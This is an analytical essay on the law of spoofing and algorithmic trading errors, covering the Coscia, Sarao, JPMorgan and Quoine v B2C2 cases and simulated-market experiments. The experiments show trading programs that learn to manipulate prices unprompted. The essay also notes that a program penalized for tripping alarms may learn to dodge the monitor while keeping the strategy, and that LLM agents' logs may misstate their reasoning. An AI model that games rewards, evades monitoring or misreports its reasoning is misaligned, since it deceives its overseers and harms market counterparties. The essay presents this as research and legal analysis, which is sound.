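Citigroup's controls were meant to catch orders sent by mistake. A spoofer sends orders deliberately, so prosecutors have to prove that the trader planned to cancel them. In the two best-known US cases, much of the evidence came from what the traders had asked programmers to build.

### A spoof in the order book

In a hypothetical corn futures market, each contract covers 5,000 bushels. Other traders are offering to sell at $3.06 a bushel or more and to buy at $3.02 or less. A spoofer wants to buy five contracts at $3.03 and sell them at $3.05.

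| Price | Other traders' orders | Spoofer's orders when buying | Spoofer's orders when selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.07 | Sell 30 | | |
| $3.06 | Sell 20 | Sell 50 | |
| $3.05 | | Sell 60 | Sell 5 (genuine) |
| $3.04 | | Sell 70 | Buy 70 |
| $3.03 | | Buy 5 (genuine) | Buy 60 |
| $3.02 | Buy 20 | | Buy 50 |
| $3.01 | Buy 30 | | |

The spoofer first places the small order to buy at $3.03, then adds large sell orders at $3.06, $3.05 and $3.04. These orders raise the number of contracts for sale from 50 to 230, and the number wanted from 50 to 55. Many trading programs treat such an imbalance as a sign that the price is about to fall, and one of them sells five contracts at $3.03 while it still can. The spoofer immediately cancels the large orders and repeats the scheme in the other direction, with a small sell order at $3.05 and large buy orders below it.

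The profit is two cents a bushel on 25,000 bushels, or $500. A market maker could post the same two small orders and earn the same $500, but would have to wait for a willing seller and then a willing buyer, and the price might move in the meantime. The large orders shorten the wait, but somebody might buy the 180 contracts and leave the spoofer with a big position to get rid of. Much of the programming in the real cases was meant to reduce that risk.

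### What the law forbids

Congress amended the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures, in 2010 to ban spoofing. The Act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". Judge Ripple (2017), writing for a federal appeals court in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, explained how spoofing differs from ordinary cancellation. Coscia had pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and asked how anyone could tell those orders from his.

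The court answered that the intent to cancel must exist when the trader places the order. A market maker who offers corn at $3.06 and withdraws the offer when a storm threatens the harvest was willing to sell when the offer went out. Traders who place stop-loss orders, or fill-or-kill orders, which the exchange cancels unless someone fills all of the order at once, also want them to trade if the right conditions arise. Prosecutors do not have to show that a spoofer's orders moved the price.

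The distinction is not clear-cut, because almost every order has conditions under which its owner would cancel it. The court dealt with this by finding that Coscia meant to cancel his large orders in all circumstances, not just some. That is nearly but not literally true, since a few of them did trade. It may be more useful to ask which outcome the trader hoped for. A market maker hopes to trade and cancels when conditions turn bad, while a spoofer hopes the large order will not trade.

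### Coscia: two programs and three cancellation rules

Michael Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them for about ten weeks from August 2011, soon after the ban took effect. In one round of copper trading, he placed an order to sell five contracts at 32755 (in the exchange's notation, the smallest price step is 5). He then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the five contracts sold. Next he placed an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and large sell orders, totalling 184 contracts, at 32770 and 32765. The small order traded, and the large ones were cancelled.

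The whole round took about two-thirds of a second and earned one price step on five contracts. Coscia's programs repeated it tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and making $1.4 million, about $3 per large order.

The prosecution's most useful witness was Jeremiah Park, who had designed the programs. Park testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market, which Park took to mean getting a reaction from other traders' algorithms. The programs cancelled the large orders in any of three circumstances:

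- after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds
- when someone filled part of a large order
- when someone had completely filled the small order

A time limit on its own proves little. The third rule is stronger evidence of intent, because it means the large orders were no longer useful once the small one had traded. The second is the strongest, because a trader who wants to sell 50 contracts and has sold three would normally still want to sell the other 47. A market maker might have an honest reason to cancel the rest, since a sudden buyer may know something the market maker doesn't. But that reason would apply to small orders too, and Coscia's programs did not cancel those when they began to fill. When CFTC lawyers asked him about the difference, Coscia said, "That's just how it was programmed."

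The trading records matched the design.

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |
| Average order as a percentage of average trade | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

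These figures show only that Coscia cancelled his orders. The evidence that he planned to came from the rules in the code and Park's account of why they were there. Ripple wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing and that the jury could rely on all of it together.

Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could trade with them, and thousands of trades did result. The court accepted that the orders could be filled but held that this did not make them honest, because he placed them to create a false impression of where the market was going. A witness from one trading firm said it lost $10,000 in an hour trading with Coscia, and a witness from another said its losses were probably "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". A jury convicted Coscia on every count in 2015, the trial judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison, and the appeals court upheld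 the conviction and the sentence.

Coscia formed his intent when he commissioned programs that would always behave this way, since he could not have considered each of those 450,000 orders in the fraction of a second before it went out. The court readily attributed that intent to every order the programs sent. Automation is therefore a weak defence for traders who use conventional software. It may even help the prosecution, because written rules are a better record of a trader's plan than the trader's memory.

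### Sarao: orders that kept their distance

Navinder Sarao left a clearer record of his intent. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), he emailed a programmer in early 2009 that he wanted to "spoof [the market] down". He later asked for an easy way to vary the size of his orders, because other traders would notice repeated sizes, "rendering my spoofing pointless". Three days later, he complained that people were trading with his spoof orders and costing him money.

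That June Sarao asked for a "cancel if close" function. The layering program he later ran on the day of the flash crash moved its four to six large sell orders about half a second after each price change to keep them from trading, whereas Coscia's program cancelled its orders as soon as they seemed likely to trade. Sarao switched his program on 3,653 times and it placed 19,888 orders, of which only 90 traded even in part. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) says he used it on at least 442 trading days. On the 12 days the CFTC examined as examples, these orders averaged 504 contracts, compared with seven for other traders' orders.

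A second program could place large orders at the best price, where they had more influence on other traders but were more likely to be filled. It used a CME rule that sends an order to the back of the queue at its price whenever its owner makes it bigger. If someone else's order joined the queue, the program added one contract to Sarao's order, which moved it behind the new one. Sarao also placed orders for 2,000 contracts by hand and cancelled them within seconds.

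| Technique | Minimum profit | Profit per contract on genuine trades, compared with other times |
|---|---|---|
| Layering program | $9.7 million | At least 1.7 times |
| Back-of-queue program | $1.3 million | At least 3.2 times |
| 2,000-contract orders by hand | $1.9 million | More than 16 times |

Spoofing by hand was by far Sarao's most profitable method per contract, so the technique did not depend on automation. The layering program was safer, and it made more money in total because it could run for minutes at a time, day after day, while he traded.

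Exchanges in the United States and Europe questioned Sarao in 2009 and 2010 about large orders that he placed and quickly cancelled, according to *Criminal Complaint* by FBI agent LaBerta (2015). Sarao replied, falsely, that he cancelled them by hand. In a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, CME reminded him that orders placed before the market opened must be genuine. A trader's explanation of a suspicious pattern gives an exchange little protection unless the exchange can check it, and CME could have asked for Sarao's program.

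Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and admitted gains of at least $12.8 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In the civil case, the court ordered him to give up $12.9 million, the sum of the three profits in the table, and pay a penalty of exactly twice that. It also banned him for life from trading futures in the United States. The original criminal charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that the judge instead imposed a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in a London jail, because of his "extraordinary cooperation". Coscia, whose profit was about a ninth of Sarao's, was sentenced to three years in prison.

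### JPMorgan and the question of deterrence

The largest case concerned traders and their supervisors more than software. In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920.2 million over hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in precious-metals and US Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016. The CFTC (2020) found that the heads of both trading desks had taken part. Schoenberg and Robinson (2020), citing court filings, reported in *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve ‘spoofing’ case* that fifteen traders had cost others in those markets more than $300 million.

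The CFTC also found that JPMorgan's brokerage had failed to supervise its staff. Its own surveillance had raised alerts, CME and the CFTC had asked questions, and one of its traders had alleged misconduct, but the brokerage did not adequately investigate or stop it. Citigroup had a similar problem in 2022, when its alerts worked but it responded to them poorly.

The settlement was far more severe than the fines for bad order limits, at more than five times the $172 million in gains that JPMorgan had to give up. On those figures, a bank would still break even if the authorities caught about one such scheme in five. A penalty of this size deters only if detection is reasonably likely, and JPMorgan's traders had been spoofing for eight years.

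Detection has probably improved. Sarao showed investigators how to spot spoofing in an order book, and the government used what it learned to reprogram its surveillance software, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. Prosecutors then charged more than a dozen people. But a rise in charges could come from better detection, more spoofing or more effort by prosecutors, so it is weak evidence about whether spoofing declined.

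The dates suggest that the first prosecution had a limited effect. A grand jury indicted Coscia on 1 October 2014. Sarao opened a new personal trading account that same month and kept spoofing until April 2015, and spoofing at JPMorgan continued into 2016, after Coscia's conviction. Other traders may have stopped, but they would not appear in any court record.

### Two programmers, two outcomes

Park built Coscia's programs and testified about them. Jitesh Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote software for Sarao from late 2011, and Thakkar himself stood trial.

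The Back-of-Book function worked much like Sarao's back-of-queue method. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018), Sarao also asked that any order using the function disappear "when the first clip is hit into it", meaning as soon as anyone traded with any part of it. Almost the same rule helped to convict Coscia. In the contract he drew up, Thakkar noted that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit" on these orders. Thakkar also knew the subject well and joined a CFTC subcommittee on high-frequency trading in 2012.

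But a rule that shows what a user intends may not show what the programmer understood. In 2009 Sarao had told a different programmer outright that he wanted to spoof. His emails to Thakkar in October and November 2011, as the CFTC quotes them, instead described functions that would keep the order at the back, increase it by one, and delete it on the first trade. A specialist might well have guessed the purpose of these functions, but such a guess is not enough for a criminal conviction.

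The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy mid-trial because there was no evidence of an agreement with Sarao. The jury split ten to two in Thakkar's favour on the two remaining counts, which were for aiding and abetting spoofing. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2019. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) notes that of the three spoofing cases the Justice Department had taken to trial by then, only Coscia's had ended in a conviction.

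The CFTC's civil case ended in a settlement that permanently dismissed the claims against Thakkar, according to Rosen (2020) in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*. Edge, however, accepted findings that it had built the function knowing that Sarao planned to spoof with it. Edge gave up the $24,200 it had charged and paid a penalty of twice that amount. The court also barred it for two years from programming for anyone in CFTC-regulated markets. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) called the action a "case of first impression" that established civil liability for companies that help others spoof.

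That overstates what a settlement can establish. Edge was winding down and had little reason to spend more on lawyers, and no judge had to decide how much a toolmaker must know to be liable. The only jury to consider nearly the same facts mostly sided with the programmer, though it applied the stricter criminal standard of proof.

Toolmakers therefore have no clear rule to follow. The WatersTechnology column *The Jitesh Thakkar Case* argues that charging developers would have a chilling effect on the industry. *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, an article by lawyers in Bloomberg Law, advises technology providers to be ready to defend themselves when their customers misbehave. The worry is reasonable for a feature with many honest uses, but weaker for custom work in which the customer asks for large visible orders that must never trade, because the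 developer can ask why anyone would want them.

A company that sells general software is in a safer position because it usually knows nothing about a particular customer's plans. The same would often be true of a company whose LLM writes trading programs on request, since the model could produce Thakkar's function for a thousand users without any employee reading a request. Aiding and abetting depends on somebody's knowledge, and it is hard to see whose would count here.

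### When nobody asked for the strategy

Coscia and Sarao thought of their strategies and then had them programmed. Suppose a firm trains a trading program by trial and error, rewards it for profit and lets it place and cancel orders freely. The program might learn that placing large orders on one side of the book improves its trades on the other side, and that it does worse when the large orders fill. It could end up trading like Coscia's software, as simulated agents have done in experiments, even though nobody at the firm had thought of spoofing.

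Most of the evidence that convicted Coscia would then be missing. The developer could truthfully testify that the only instruction was to make money. No single line of code would cancel an order after a partial fill, because the behaviour would be spread across thousands or millions of numbers that the program adjusted during training. The fill rates would look just as bad, but in Coscia's case they mattered as evidence of a person's plan, and here no person would have had one. The ban applies to "any person" who places orders with the intent to cancel, and under present law software is not a person.

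An LLM agent might leave better evidence of purpose because it reasons in words. If its log includes a statement that a large order should push the price down, investigators have something like Park's testimony in writing. But the log may not accurately describe what produced the order, and even an accurate log would not show that the agent's owner wanted it to trade this way.

A manager who notices that a program's large orders almost never trade, works out why and leaves it running has made much the same choice as Coscia. A rule based purely on intent therefore gives firms a bad incentive, because they are safest if they don't check how their programs trade.

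Legal scholars saw the difficulty early. In *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts* (2014), Scopino, a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, started from the fact that computers rather than people now make many trading decisions. Scopino's later book, *Algo Bots and the Law*, discusses unpredictable AI programs as a separate problem within fraud law and distinguishes recklessness from specific intent. Yesha Yadav goes further in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), arguing that intent, negligence and strict liability are all poorly suited to algorithmic markets. In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argue that the opacity of systems that learn undermines tests of both intent and causation, so a prosecutor could fail even after finding a suitable defendant.

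### Recklessness, supervision and effects

US futures law already has several grounds for liability besides intent to cancel. The first four in this table come from the order against Sarao, and the last from the JPMorgan case.

| Ground | State of mind | What else the CFTC must show |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Intent to cancel when placing the order | No effect on the price |
| Manipulation | Specific intent to influence the price | An artificial price that the trader caused |
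| Attempted manipulation | Intent to influence the price | An act toward that end |
| Fraudulent scheme | Intent or recklessness | A deceptive device or practice |
| Failure to supervise | None | Inadequate supervision by a registered firm |

Recklessness means, roughly, ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have been aware of it. It could cover a firm that gives a profit-seeking program complete freedom to place and cancel orders and never checks what the program does. As researchers publish more about programs that learn to manipulate markets, such a firm will find it harder to claim surprise. But Sarao's case offers little guidance on how much carelessness counts as reckless, because his emails made his intent so plain that the court did not need to decide.

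Failure to supervise looks like a better fit, because it concerns something a firm can control. A firm could run the comparisons that helped to convict Coscia every day. It could calculate how often each program's large and small orders fill and how long they stay open, and investigate any program whose large orders almost never trade while its small orders on the other side do. These checks don't require a theory of what a machine intends. Firms would also lose the advantage of not checking, because that would itself be the offence.

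It has two weaknesses. The duty falls on registered firms, and neither Sarao nor Edge had ever registered with the CFTC. Traders can also evade fixed statistical tests. Sarao varied his order sizes to avoid attention, and told Thakkar that an order which kept changing by one contract had "started to look a little strange". If developers penalize a program for setting off an alarm, it may learn to avoid the alarm while keeping the strategy.

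A third approach is to ignore the state of mind and judge the orders by their effects. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation partly takes this approach. Part of its definition of market manipulation covers orders that are likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, except those placed for legitimate reasons and in line with accepted market practice. That part does not mention intent, so it could cover a spoofing strategy that a program learned.

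The effect is hard to measure. Sarao admitted that his orders had created artificial prices on at least 12 days, but outside researchers who examined the May 2010 order book estimated that orders like his moved the price by a tiny fraction of a basis point. If experts can disagree that much about a trader who confessed, they will also disagree about programs that nobody suspects of bad motives. A genuine large order also moves prices, and its owner may cancel it for good reasons. Strict liability for every misleading cancellation would probably make market makers offer to buy and sell less.

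The remedy could vary with the degree of fault. Taking back the profit from a spoofing strategy that a program learned requires no proof of a guilty mind, and it removes the firm's reason to keep running the strategy. Penalties for the firm can depend on whether it supervised the program properly, and prison makes sense only for people who knew the program was spoofing.

### US enforcement policy since 2025

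US enforcement policy has recently shifted its focus from technical violations to clear misconduct. In 2025 the CFTC clarified that its staff should refer only material compliance violations to its enforcement division, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. Clifford Chance (2026) reports that the CFTC's enforcement director, David Miller, has since said that the "era of regulation by enforcement is over" and named five priorities. One is disruptive trading, which includes spoofing.

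Under a new policy on criminal referrals, the CFTC considers whether a defendant is a repeat offender. It also planned to list every criminal offence in its area, and the state of mind each requires, by 9 May 2026, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Issues New Policy on Criminal Enforcement for Regulatory Violations*. Such a list makes the existing standards easier to find but does not extend them to a strategy that nobody intended. On 19 May 2026 the enforcement division replaced its policy on firms that report their own violations and cooperate, according to Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Division of Enforcement Issues New Cooperation Policy*. Credit for self-reporting could be valuable here because a firm that finds spoofing in a program it trained will probably know about it long before the CFTC does.

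These priorities suit cases like Coscia's or Sarao's better than cases in which a program learned its strategy. For a learned strategy, the most promising charge is weak supervision, which can look like a compliance matter until the harm is large. JPMorgan's failure would surely have counted as material after eight years and $300 million of losses. But if a small firm never checks what its program has learned, its case might never reach the enforcement division.

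## Quoine v B2C2: who bears the loss when programs trade at an absurd price

The rules in Coscia's programs helped convict him because they showed what he had planned. Judges in Singapore treated a program similarly in a civil dispute between Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, a trading firm. On 19 April 2017, B2C2's program sold ether, a cryptocurrency, to two other Quoine customers at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

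B2C2 won. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Simon Thorley, the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court, ruled for it on 14 March 2019. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed on 24 February 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract.

### A password change and a fallback price

Quoine was also the main market maker on its own exchange. Its technology chief estimated that it made about 98% of market-making trades. Its quoting program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to set Quoine's offers. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords on several systems but forgot to update the quoting program. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine didn't notice, because the alert for this fault was switched off. Over the next six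 days, other traders used up the old orders.

By late on 19 April the order book was almost empty. Two customers, Yu Tomita and the trading firm Pulsar, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly estimated what it would cost them to buy the ether back at the prices on the book, and with few sellers left, the estimate jumped. The software treated both customers as unable to repay and bought ether for them with market orders.

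The best price left was B2C2's. Its program normally worked out its offers from the 20 best orders on the book, and would have stopped running without any price to start from. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of it, had therefore added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market price was about 0.04. B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. (The appeal judgment counts 13 trades and the trial judgment seven, but the amounts are the same.)

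The exchange's software spent about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had only about 13.5, because the software never checked Pulsar's balance. Checking it would have prevented most of the loss, and so would setting a worst acceptable price on each forced order. CME's futures market already had that protection in 2010.

At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". By the time Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges.

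### What the contract allowed

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine argued that this bound only its customers, but the judges held that it bound Quoine too. Quoine also relied on a risk statement, posted on its website four weeks before the trades, under which it could cancel a trade at an "aberrant value". All five appeal judges found that this statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without telling customers that their terms had changed. The majority added that the price was not aberrant in the statement's sense, since B2C2's program had offered exactly the price Boonen set.

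Other exchanges can easily avoid this part of the ruling. Daley (2019), in a commentary on the trial judgment, pointed to the "evident inadequacies" of Quoine's terms. An exchange that clearly tells its customers when it will cancel trades would probably be allowed to cancel them.

Thorley did not order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much since 2017. He left the amount of damages for a later hearing. The appeal judges overturned his separate finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2. Neither judgment decided whether Quoine could recover anything from Pulsar or Tomita.

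### Whose knowledge counts

Without a right to cancel, Quoine had to argue that the sales were invalid because of a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side knew it. If a seller writes a price "per pound" when it should be "per piece", a buyer who notices can't insist on the written price. If the other side didn't know of the mistake but should have, a court can still set the contract aside, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

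These rules assume somebody knows about the contract when it is made, and here nobody did. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so Thorley looked to the person who had made it work as it did. The appeal judges agreed. They asked, roughly, whether Boonen knew or should have known, when he chose the fallback price, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from that.

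The judges decided that Boonen did not know the other side would be trading by mistake and was not trying to exploit anyone. He had twice lowered the fallback price, which had once been 50 bitcoin. He mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in very unusual markets, and he thought a trade at the fallback price was unlikely. Thorley called the choice opportunistic but not sinister.

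The majority also held that the buyers were not mistaken about a term of the contract. The exchange's software had ordered ether for them at the best available price, and they received it at that price. They had wrongly assumed that Quoine's exchange would work properly, and B2C2 had nothing to do with its failure.

Thorley had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* points out that the appeal court extended this period to the moment the contract was made. An operator who discovers a fault and lets the program go on profiting from it may therefore lose the trades. This is sensible, but it also gives operators a reason not to look for faults. A rule based on intent similarly gives a firm a reason not to check whether its program has learned to spoof.

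The law scholars Low and Mik objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority answered that the programmer need only foresee the kind of mistake, not its details. This test works for a program built as a trap, such as one that posts absurd offers and waits for typing errors. But the majority then cleared Boonen partly because he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" of events, beginning with the fault in Quoine's quoting program. That seems to require the details it had just said were unnecessary. A programmer can realise that hardly anyone would knowingly pay 250 times the market price without predicting a password error.

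### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, agreed that the strict rule on mistake did not fit, but would have used the court's more flexible powers to set the trades aside. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen's email made it obvious that one would have. In such a case, Mance thought, the trades should be reversible if nobody else would be harmed.

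His best argument is that the majority left out the state of the market at the time, which in an ordinary case is central evidence of what a trader knew. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges. If Boonen had been at his desk that night and had agreed to each sale himself, he would have known that the buyers were making a mistake. B2C2 would then have had a much weaker case for keeping the money, so the majority's approach puts a firm in a better legal position if its staff are asleep when the trades happen.

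The majority replied that everyone had chosen to trade through programs without asking for a right to review the results. If a court can review a price afterward, neither side can be sure that a completed trade is final. B2C2, for example, had already resold roughly 1,000 of the bitcoin, so after the reversal it had to find that amount elsewhere. Mance noted that B2C2 had not argued that the resales should prevent a reversal, and he would have protected outsiders who had bought in good faith.

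Mance has the better case on these facts, because at 250 times the market price something had clearly gone wrong. At twice the market price there might be doubt, and his test sets no numerical threshold. Traders in unclear cases would have to wait for a court to decide whether they had a contract.

### When an LLM chooses the price

Fu observes in *Algorithmic Contracts* that contract law was built for two people reaching an agreement, and that it is harder to apply to software that makes contracts without human thought at the time. It is harder still to apply to LLM agents. Thorley expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

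The Singapore approach depends on a person having chosen the price, or at least the rule that produced it, and not on the program being repeatable. If Boonen had told his program to pick a random price between 9 and 11 bitcoin, the judges could still have asked him why. LLM agents are usually not deterministic, as the replays by Barton and colleagues illustrated, but even an LLM set up to give the same reply every time could surprise its developer.

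With an LLM agent, one company trains the model, another may build the agent, and a user tells it to sell some ether at a good price. If the agent misplaces a decimal point and asks for 10 bitcoin, and another program accepts, perhaps none of these people planned to exploit a mistake. On the majority's reasoning, the sale would then probably stand.

The agent's owner could just as easily lose. Suppose the agent sells ether at 0.004 bitcoin, a tenth of the market price. A human buyer who notices the error might not be able to keep the bargain. If the buyer is a conventional program, a court would look at what its programmer knew. The programmer probably never thought about such a case, so the agent's owner would bear the loss. That is harsh but defensible, since the owner chose to use the agent and could have set a hard limit on the price.

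The hardest case is an LLM agent that recognises someone else's mistake. The agent might write in its log that the price is clearly wrong and that it should buy before the seller corrects it. A court could treat this as the owner's knowledge, much as the law often treats an employee's knowledge as the employer's. Owners could then no longer claim ignorance because they were asleep during the trade, but they would have a reason to keep fewer logs.

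Mance's test is well suited to LLM agents and would need little change, because it depends on the price and the circumstances rather than on what a developer could predict. But it works best where there is a market price for comparison. If an agent overpays by half for a used car or custom software, no reasonable person may be certain that it malfunctioned, and owners who simply regret a purchase would be tempted to blame the agent. The majority thought Parliament might be better placed to redesign the law more deeply if that were ever needed.

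### How US exchanges cancel trades

US stock exchanges avoid most questions about what traders knew by looking mainly at the price. Before the flash crash of May 2010, they could cancel a trade if its price differed by a set percentage from a reference price, usually the last sale. The minimum was 10% for stocks up to $25, 5% up to $50 and 3% above that, or 10% for any event that involved at least five stocks. The exchanges could choose a higher threshold, and after the crash they chose 60%. Five days after the crash, Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, told Congress that the exchanges had cancelled trades in 286 securities.

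In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), which approved new rules that September, the SEC criticised how the exchanges had picked the figure. Traders could not have known it in advance, and BATS said that choosing it had delayed the announcement. Until the announcement, people who had bought during the crash didn't know which of their trades would be cancelled.

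Suppose a stock traded at $40 before the crash. A trader bought 100 shares at $14, 65% below that price, and sold them minutes later at $28, 30% below it, for an apparent profit of $1,400. The exchanges then cancelled the purchase but not the sale. With the stock back at $40, the trader had to buy 100 shares to deliver and lost $1,200. Traders who expect such cancellations may avoid buying in a crash, even when their buying might have helped stop it. Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash* quotes the regulators' report, which found that uncertainty about cancellations can affect traders' "willingness to provide liquidity".

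The cut-off was also hard on sellers who missed it by a percentage point. The new rules set the thresholds in advance for most large events.

| Event | Exchanges cancel trades at least this far from the reference price |
|---|---|
| A circuit breaker pauses one stock | 10%, 5% or 3%, depending on the share price |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% |

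Exchanges kept some discretion, including over the reference price in large events. They normally had to act within 30 minutes of detecting an erroneous trade. The rules let an exchange depart from the usual percentages because of a fault in its own systems, but not because of a fault in a trading firm's. One critic warned that a trader could push an event into the 30% category by causing a wild price in one more stock. The SEC answered that it would pursue manipulation and watch how the thresholds worked.

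In November 2010 the SEC also banned the stub quotes that had produced many of the cancelled trades. Market makers now had to quote within 8% to 30% of the best price, depending on the stock and time of day (Langton, 2010, *SEC approves new rule blocking market maker 'stub quotes'*). B2C2's fallback price was much like a stub quote, since its author hardly expected anyone to trade at it. A similar ban on Quoine's exchange would have kept that price off the order book, and nobody would have had to decide afterward whether the trades were valid.

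### Why most of Knight's trades stood

Knight Capital's trading glitch in August 2012 tested the new thresholds. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One of the six was Wizzard Software, whose shares rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before.

The event involved far more than 20 stocks, so the 30% threshold presumably applied. Most of Knight's trades were probably well within it, because the router mainly erred in how much it traded. The people on the other side had no reason to suspect a mistake. They kept their trades, and Knight bore its $460 million loss.

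In 2010 Knight's general counsel complained about the lack of clear guidelines for cancelling trades after the flash crash, but the firm also asked the SEC for an approach based on principles rather than fixed percentages. Two years later the fixed percentages left Knight little room to argue. CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012) reports that Schapiro said afterward that "clearly defined rules" had given the market certainty about which trades could be cancelled.

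### Reversal without a free escape

A firm that can undo its mistakes for free has less reason to prevent them, as Merrill Lynch's loose order limits suggest. A price threshold for cancelling trades also has the odd effect that, in a large event, a firm that pays 25% too much bears the loss, while one that pays 35% too much gets its money back.

The justification is that the other side's claim weakens as the price becomes more extreme. The SEC reasoned that exchanges should cancel a trade only when its price was so far from the market price that both parties should have suspected an error. Traders don't plan a business around selling ether at 250 times its value, but a market maker that sold to Knight at a few percent above the usual price was doing its normal job, and might stop if exchanges took such profits away.

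Like FIA, four firms that commented on the 2010 rules, including Knight, preferred correcting the price over cancelling the trade. If the exchange had changed the purchase price in the $40 example from $14 to $28, the trader would have broken even instead of owing shares. The original seller would still have lost 30%, which gives sellers a reason to be careful.

This would have worked less well for Quoine, because B2C2's program had already resold around 1,000 of the 3,092 bitcoin it received, and a sale at 30% above the market price would have given it only about 16. Quoine could have reversed the trades and paid any extra it cost B2C2 to buy back the bitcoin it had resold. If bitcoin had risen 5% by then, the compensation would have been worth about 50 bitcoin. Quoine, as the careless party, would have paid for the harm its reversal caused, and B2C2 would have lost only a windfall.

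An exchange could apply the same rule to LLM agents without deciding what anyone knew, if it published the threshold in advance and acted quickly. It would still need control of both accounts, and once an agent has sent cryptocurrency to an outside address, there might be nobody who has that control.

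## Experiments in which profit-seeking agents manipulate, collude or deceive

Researchers have tested whether software told only to make money will spoof, fix prices or lie on its own. They used trading programs in simulated markets and LLM agents running simulated shops. The agents often found forbidden strategies, although some tests left them few other ways to make money.

### Learning to move prices

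Most of the trading experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) used this method to study what encourages traders to spoof. They wrote the manipulative actions into the model, so their program could learn when to spoof but could not discover spoofing on its own.

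Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm to search for the most profitable way to trade in an artificial market. The algorithm kept the best of many random strategies and recombined them over 15 million simulated runs. It found a pump-and-dump scheme: the program pushed the price up, trend-following traders joined in, and the program sold at the higher price. Mizuta then repeated the search as a backtest, using recorded prices that the program's trades could not change, and the manipulation did not appear. A firm that trains a program only on past prices is therefore less likely to create a manipulative program by accident. But a backtest can't show whether a program that keeps learning in a real market will start to manipulate it.

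Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, built a market of 1,010 simulated traders. Ten of them imitated high-frequency firms that predict the next price move from the balance of buy and sell orders. Byrd added a learning trader. Its reward was its profit minus a small fee for every message to the exchange, with no term for spoofing. The trader always bought the same number of shares, so it could not earn more just by taking bigger positions. It could buy at once, place a buy order slightly below the market price, sell, cancel its orders or wait.

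Byrd also trained a detector to recognise spoofing from sequences of 20 orders and cancellations, with a spoofer written by hand as the example.

| Trader | Average profit per day | Spoofing score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rules, written by hand | $517 | 0.000 |
| Learner that can only buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 |
| Spoofing rules, written by hand | $48,627 | 0.842 |
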